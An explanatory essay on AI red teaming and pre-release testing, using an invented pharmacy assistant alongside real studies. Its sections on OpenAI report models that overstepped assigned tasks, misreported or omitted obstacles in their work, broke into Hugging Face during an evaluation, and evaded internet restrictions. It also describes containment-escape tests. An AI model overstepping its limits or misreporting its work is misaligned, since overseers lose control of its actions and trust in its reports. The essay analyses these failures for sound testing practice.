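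Real repairs have similar side effects. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it tightened the model's default limits on high-risk requests about computer security. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledges that this restricts some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the security work it still allows. People who want to fix a flaw often have to ask the same questions as people who want to exploit it, so a stricter limit will usually block some requests from both groups.

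Repairs that work individually can also fail in combination. The pharmacy's assistant might now ask who a medicine is for, what else they take, whether they have an ulcer and whether they are about to drive. Each question closes a gap, but a customer who has to answer all four before she can buy throat sweets may start tapping "no" without reading, and then none of them protects her. The team therefore has to test the whole product after each round of repairs, as well as the repaired part.

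### Resistance, inertia and the regulatory minimum

The pharmacy's chief pharmacist wanted the gap closed and could make others help. Testers often lack support from someone like that. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included technology company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager. The paper identifies three patterns that keep organisations from finding harms or acting on them.

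They call the first *organisational resistance* and connect it with timing. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch. One contractor had tested an AI system for weather forecasting. His team first made it produce fake disaster reports, which the leaders thought might make good social media promotion. Then the team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders had no remedy, because the weakness was in the system's architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, leaving the weakness in place.

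In the second pattern, *organisational inertia*, red teaming finds little because of how the organisation runs it. A manager told one outside expert to use his imagination, saying that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. This advice encourages new ideas, but it means nobody checks whether the old attacks still work. The pharmacy's regression test exists because engineers may not have fixed those attacks, or an update may make them work again.

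The third pattern is settling for the regulatory minimum, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". An engineer at an online shopping company said that violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single her company out. She said it aimed to be the second least compliant company, since being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The pharmacy could reason the same way. If the rules only required it to take recalled goods off its shelves, its branches would already comply, and the assistant could keep recommending the syrup.

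The people who report problems also tend to have little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a fault in the architecture has to tell the people who designed it, possibly a few days before launch.

Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen and suggest how, but they can't show how often. The researchers recruited through social and professional networks and asked interviewees to suggest others, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The accounts come almost entirely from the testers' side, and the leaders who stopped the weather test might have given a different reason.

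Some of the findings are probably specific to China. One interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion. A team in Britain or the United States is unlikely to receive such a list. The reluctance to reopen a finished design seems much less specific to China, since late changes cost money everywhere.

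### Two release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI responded differently to warnings before two planned launches. In April 2025, it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In September 2026, it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data, and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse.

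No release test measured sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user trials overrule its testers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the figures look good.

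OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to complete long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and did not always report its actions accurately.

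The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off between the two. Developers want a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit set on purpose. As with the pharmacy's recall notices, the model got better on one measure and worse on another.

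#### What differed

The clearest difference is that by 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question, whereas in 2025 the testers had only an impression to set against the favourable figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September with the previous model, includes evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. OpenAI had also built a test from the incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it oversteps its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. So when GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its limits, the company could compare it with its predecessor's results.

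The tests may not fully explain the decision. OpenAI was under far more scrutiny in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. Three days before news of the decision, it had reported that another model had evaded its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from a bad release, whatever its tests showed. The rule it adopted in 2025 may also have helped, but nobody has published an account of the discussion that led to the decision.

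OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure in a long article, but most of what is publicly known about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Jain's remarks to the press. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names the model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The press accounts don't identify the two evaluations, give the scores, or state what score would have been good enough.

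That last omission makes the decision hard to judge, because the next model also had a problem with honest reporting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's failures and keep using the same base model, with further training that rewarded correct behaviour. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae adds that OpenAI is investigating why. This failing may have been milder than the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have judged the model safe enough overall. An outsider can't tell which without knowing the scores and the standard.

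### Testing early and testing late

The weather system and cough syrup examples both suggest testing early. If the branch manager had spoken up while the engineers were choosing their data sources, the engineers could have added a recall field to the catalogue in an hour. A month before release, they have to change how the assistant uses a stock system that every branch depends on. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, partly because early changes are easier and partly because people have less to defend while a design is still changing. Their interviews make the argument plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much work any change took.

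Early findings take the least work to fix, but they are easy to dismiss because they are often the hardest to prove. At the design stage, the branch manager can only predict that the assistant will recommend recalled syrup, and an engineer can reply that it won't. Later, a tester can show the engineer 14 bad answers out of 20.

Some failures also can't appear until the product exists. The table uses gaps from the invented pharmacy.

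| Stage | What the team can examine | A gap it can find | A gap it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written design | Requirements and planned data sources | Recalled goods count as in stock | The assistant refuses safe goods after a repair |
| Working assistant | Its answers | It refuses children's paracetamol | The ordering program sends a decongestant instead of a saltwater spray |
| Complete service | Everything from question to parcel | The substituted decongestant | Real customers tap "no" without reading |
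| Limited release | Real customers | The unread questions | A rare drug combination |

One of Ren's interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot, and psychologists had advised on its design and testing. Their questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI. Many also grew impatient with the length, so the team shortened them. The psychologists were used to patients answering a therapist's questions, and the difference became apparent only when people used the chatbot.

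A test late in development can still miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on real users before the full launch, when a team can learn most about how people respond. But the test mainly measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

OpenAI now divides the process into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next. It first trains and tests the model in closed environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to outsiders. In the first stage, it has its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their restrictions, which tests the containment before anyone relies on the new model's good behaviour. A small company can't copy this, but it can keep its early findings and test them again later. The pharmacy could write its acceptance test on the day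 of the premortem and run it as soon as the assistant can answer a question.

### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to do adversarial testing. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which can perform many different tasks and are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can add others.

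Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act's preamble adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

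The pharmacy chain is not such a provider, because it built its assistant on another company's model. Article 55 may require that company to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't require anyone to test how the pharmacy's assistant responds to a request for cough syrup during a recall.

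## What a clean result does and does not show

Article 55 doesn't apply to the invented pharmacy chain, so the chain has to decide for itself when it has tested enough. Its engineers have now closed every gap the team knows about. The assistant gave no dangerous advice in 300 more test conversations. The chief pharmacist, who has to approve the release, asks how much that proves.

### No failures in 300 conversations

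Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in a fraction *p* of conversations, independently of one another. The chance that none of the 300 conversations contains any is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the assistant would seldom pass. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so it would usually pass.

Statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. For 300 conversations with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

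The 300 clean conversations can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 pieces of dangerous advice in a million customer conversations. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean conversations, and even that would allow 100 failures in a million.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that clean results are still worth having when the harm in question is fairly common. Their value as evidence depends on how much more likely a safer product is to produce them than a more dangerous one. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of conversations is about 4.5 times as likely to get through 300 conversations without failing as one that fails in 1%. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only about 1.2. The pharmacy's test is therefore decent evidence about frequent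 failures but almost no evidence about rare ones, which can still be fatal.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

Testers seldom write 300 unrelated conversations. Suppose the pharmacy's testers wrote 12 and made 25 versions of each, changing the customer's age or symptoms. If the assistant handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well, so the later versions add little information. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly the results within a group are correlated. With 25 versions and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 88 unrelated ones. The upper bound rises to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but it always raises the bound when results within a group are positively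 correlated.

A bigger problem is that testers and customers ask about different things. A father asks for something natural for his eight-month-old's cough, and the assistant recommends a honey and lemon syrup. Honey can cause botulism, a rare but dangerous illness, in babies under one. The assistant normally asks who a medicine is for, but the chain's catalogue lists this syrup as a food. None of the 300 test conversations mentioned a baby, so the assistant could give every such parent the same bad advice and still pass every test. The 1% bound holds only for the mix of conversations the testers wrote.

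Kaur measured this mismatch by comparing the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, on both a measure of wording and a measure of meaning. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from what real attackers type, but ordinary use matters more for the pharmacy.

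In *Reality Check*, a position paper on how to evaluate AI, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine how common they are. In field testing, people use the system in its normal setting. The pharmacy could run a field test by releasing the assistant to customers at two branches and having a pharmacist read a random sample of their conversations. The rule of three would then apply to conversations close to real use, though customers who agree to try a new app may be younger and healthier than the rest.

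A count of zero also means only that the reviewer noticed no failures. If the reviewer catches half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 2%.

Finally, a team can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations, and the engineers respond to each failure with a repair that changes nothing. A run of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it shows no failures. Ten such runs have about a 40% chance of including at least one clean run. A chief pharmacist who sees only the clean run will think the repairs worked, so she should ask how many runs came before it.

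### Whether the testers would have found anything

The rule of three is even less suited to a skilled red teamer, who bases each attempt on the previous answer. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts by one expert as a single trial, because none is independent of the others. It is more useful to ask whether this expert would have found a gap if there had been one.

A company can borrow the *positive control* from laboratory science and give the same testers a system known to have the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a red team flags 90% of dangerous products and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean report from that team is nine times as likely for an acceptable product as for a dangerous one. If the team still flags 90% of dangerous products but also flags 85% of acceptable ones, a clean report is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable product. A red team's success rate on its own is therefore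 a poor measure of how much to trust its clean reports. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, yet almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

The pharmacy could check its testers in an afternoon. An engineer switches off the recall list in a test copy of the app and gives it to the testers without telling anyone. If they miss the recalled cough syrup, their clean report on the real version is little evidence that its guardrails work.

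It is less clear what the chain should conclude if the testers find the planted gap, because the engineer can only plant one that somebody has already thought of. Software engineers have planted defects in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports critics' objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

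### Estimating what two teams missed

Most searches find something, and the team then wants to know how much is left to find. Biologists face a similar question when they count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many in the second batch are marked, the population is probably small.

The pharmacy can do the same with two teams that search separately and don't compare notes. Say the first finds 20 gaps and the second finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the gaps in the product, then its 15 findings are 30% of the total, which must be 50. As a formula,

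total ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different gaps, which leaves an estimated 21 that neither has seen.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of 5 instead of 6 would raise the total to 60, and an overlap of 7 would lower it to about 43. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same gap, and with numbers this small, one such decision can change the estimate by ten.

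The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the calculation assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. In the example below, the product really has 100 gaps. Ten are easy to find, like the paracetamol overdose, and 90 are hard, like the parcel.

| | Easy gaps | Hard gaps | All gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Found by the first team | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Found by the second team | 6 | 9 | 15 |
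| Expected overlap | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |

The teams get the same results as before, so they again estimate 50 gaps in total, with 21 unseen, but 71 are actually unseen. Both teams found most of the easy gaps, and that overlap made the search look nearly complete.

The estimate can also be too high if the two teams look for different things, as a team of pharmacists and a team of security specialists would, because their findings will overlap less. A company that mixes its testers' backgrounds to find more gaps therefore makes the estimate less reliable. It should still mix them, because finding gaps matters more than estimating how many remain.

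#### Tests of the method on software

Briand and colleagues checked estimates of this kind against eight requirements documents whose defects were already known. Each document had 15 to 29 defects, and six to eight professionals at NASA had inspected it separately. The researchers combined these readers into every possible group of a given size and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

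Most of the estimates were too low. The researchers considered a method satisfactory if its estimates were typically within 20% of the true number, without wild errors. No method met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even their preferred method, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

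So the pharmacy would do better to have four or more people search separately than to compare two teams, and to treat the resulting estimate as a minimum. Even that advice may not carry over to a chatbot, because it comes from inspections of requirements documents, which, unlike a chatbot, have a fixed text that an inspector can read to the end. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most of the software research had evaluated the methods and that experience of applying them was still lacking. No one seems to have published a study applying the two-team calculation to AI red teaming.

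#### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

Researchers have applied a related idea to AI, estimating how likely the next use is to reveal a new gap rather than how many gaps remain. An old statistical rule, the *Good–Turing estimate*, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If nine kinds of failure each appeared once in 300 conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 9/300, or 3%. This is closer to what a company wants to know, since 21 unseen gaps matter little if customers almost never run into them.

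Such an estimate is hard to check because, as *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out, a bug report doesn't record how many users encountered the bug. That paper therefore tested its estimate on simulated defects. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) used records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers sorted them into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random, as if testing a new product, and calculated an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, even if the team stops testing when it likes the result.

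The method needed 3,045 sessions on average before it could certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Many of these failures were presumably ordinary programming mistakes, and new kinds would have been rarer if the categories had been broader. But the result suggests that new kinds of failure keep appearing for a long time when people can ask a system for almost anything.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for how bad a failure is. If a failure is rare enough, no feasible number of sessions will reveal it, however many people it could hurt, so the pharmacy has to look for such failures by reasoning about what could go wrong.

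### Red teaming as an approval stamp

Few companies publish enough for an outsider to do any of these calculations. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined the research literature and six public accounts of red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at a hacker convention. They criticised the usual aim, which was to uncover "harmful" behaviour of any sort. Developers hoped this would lead to a varied search, but testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easy to provoke and may have left harder areas untouched. If nobody tested those areas, a clean result is no evidence that they are safe.

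There was also no standard for what to report. Only half of the accounts included examples of the harmful behaviour. One company released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, while others withheld details they considered too sensitive. Exercises also differed in what happened afterwards, including whether and how anyone fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer, such as who is responsible for each fix and how anyone will know it worked.

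They accept that red teaming may be useful behind closed doors, but they worry that a company can answer every safety concern by saying it has red-teamed its product, which they think "verges on security theater". The pharmacy could easily do this by writing "Tested by independent experts" in its app store listing. The claim would be true even if the experts had spent two days testing only whether the assistant would swear.

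#### What a defined test can support

The criticism is weaker when a red team's results are one part of a written argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer's assistant could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend cause large-scale harm.

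Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Red teamers with at least the novice's access and resources then try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer measures how long they take. To estimate the remaining risk, the developer combines those times with expert estimates of how much effort real misusers would put in. Testing continues after release, and the developer commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access before the estimated risk crosses the limit.

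This answers most of the criticism. The scope is limited to one kind of harm by one kind of person, and repairs have a trigger and a deadline. The test is also useful without a clean result. If capable testers get through but need months to do it, the developer learns something it would not have learned from finding no failures. The pharmacy could test for manipulation by the vitamin company in the same way, giving testers everything a seller can edit and more time than a marketing department would spend. If the testers need six weeks to shift a recommendation worth a few hundred pounds, the vitamin company probably won't bother trying.

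But the example is hypothetical, and its conclusion depends on the accuracy of the experts' guesses about misusers. It also covers only people who mean harm. The man with the cold wasn't trying to get around any safeguards, so measuring effort doesn't help estimate how many customers like him there will be. Using testers who are more skilled than the user makes the test stricter when the user is an attacker, but it may make the test easier to pass when the user is ill, in a hurry and bad at explaining himself.

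#### Whether reporting has improved

The evidence on reporting since 2024 is limited and not encouraging. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were.

One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reports that the model gave a response judged harmful on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were judged harmful. A reader therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

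Claude 2 dates from 2023, and the review doesn't compare older documents with newer ones, so it can't show a trend. Kaur also works at the research arm of a security company, which has some interest in finding other people's tests inadequate. Still, the missing numbers are easy to publish. When OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits in none of the test cases, the strength of that result depended on how many cases there were and how much they differed.

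The term "AI red teaming" also has no settled definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) limits its argument to jailbreaking, a narrower practice, because the term is so broad. Two companies can both report that red teaming found no serious problems, even if one hired doctors to test its product for three months and the other ran a program overnight.

### When the test causes the harm

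When a system can act, a failure during testing may hurt someone, though everything above assumes it won't. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test. In OpenAI's case, those systems belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The developers put outsiders at risk while trying to measure a danger before release.

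A hazard analysis that starts with the product in customers' hands can easily miss hazards that arise during testing. For instance, the pharmacy's STPA diagram leaves out the test copy of the app. That copy has its own stock counts, but it sends orders to the real ordering program because nobody gave it a separate one.

The team runs a program that imitates 2,000 customers. The assistant answers all of them safely, but the program places their orders through the real ordering system, which sets the goods aside, including the last morning-after pills at three branches. An hour later, a woman asks for one and learns that there are none left, yet the test report shows 2,000 conversations and no failures.

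The team already knew that customers could go without urgent medicines, but had looked for this hazard only in what the assistant told customers. Before the next run, the engineers should disconnect the test copy from everything that can affect a real customer, and somebody with the authority to stop the test should watch the live systems.
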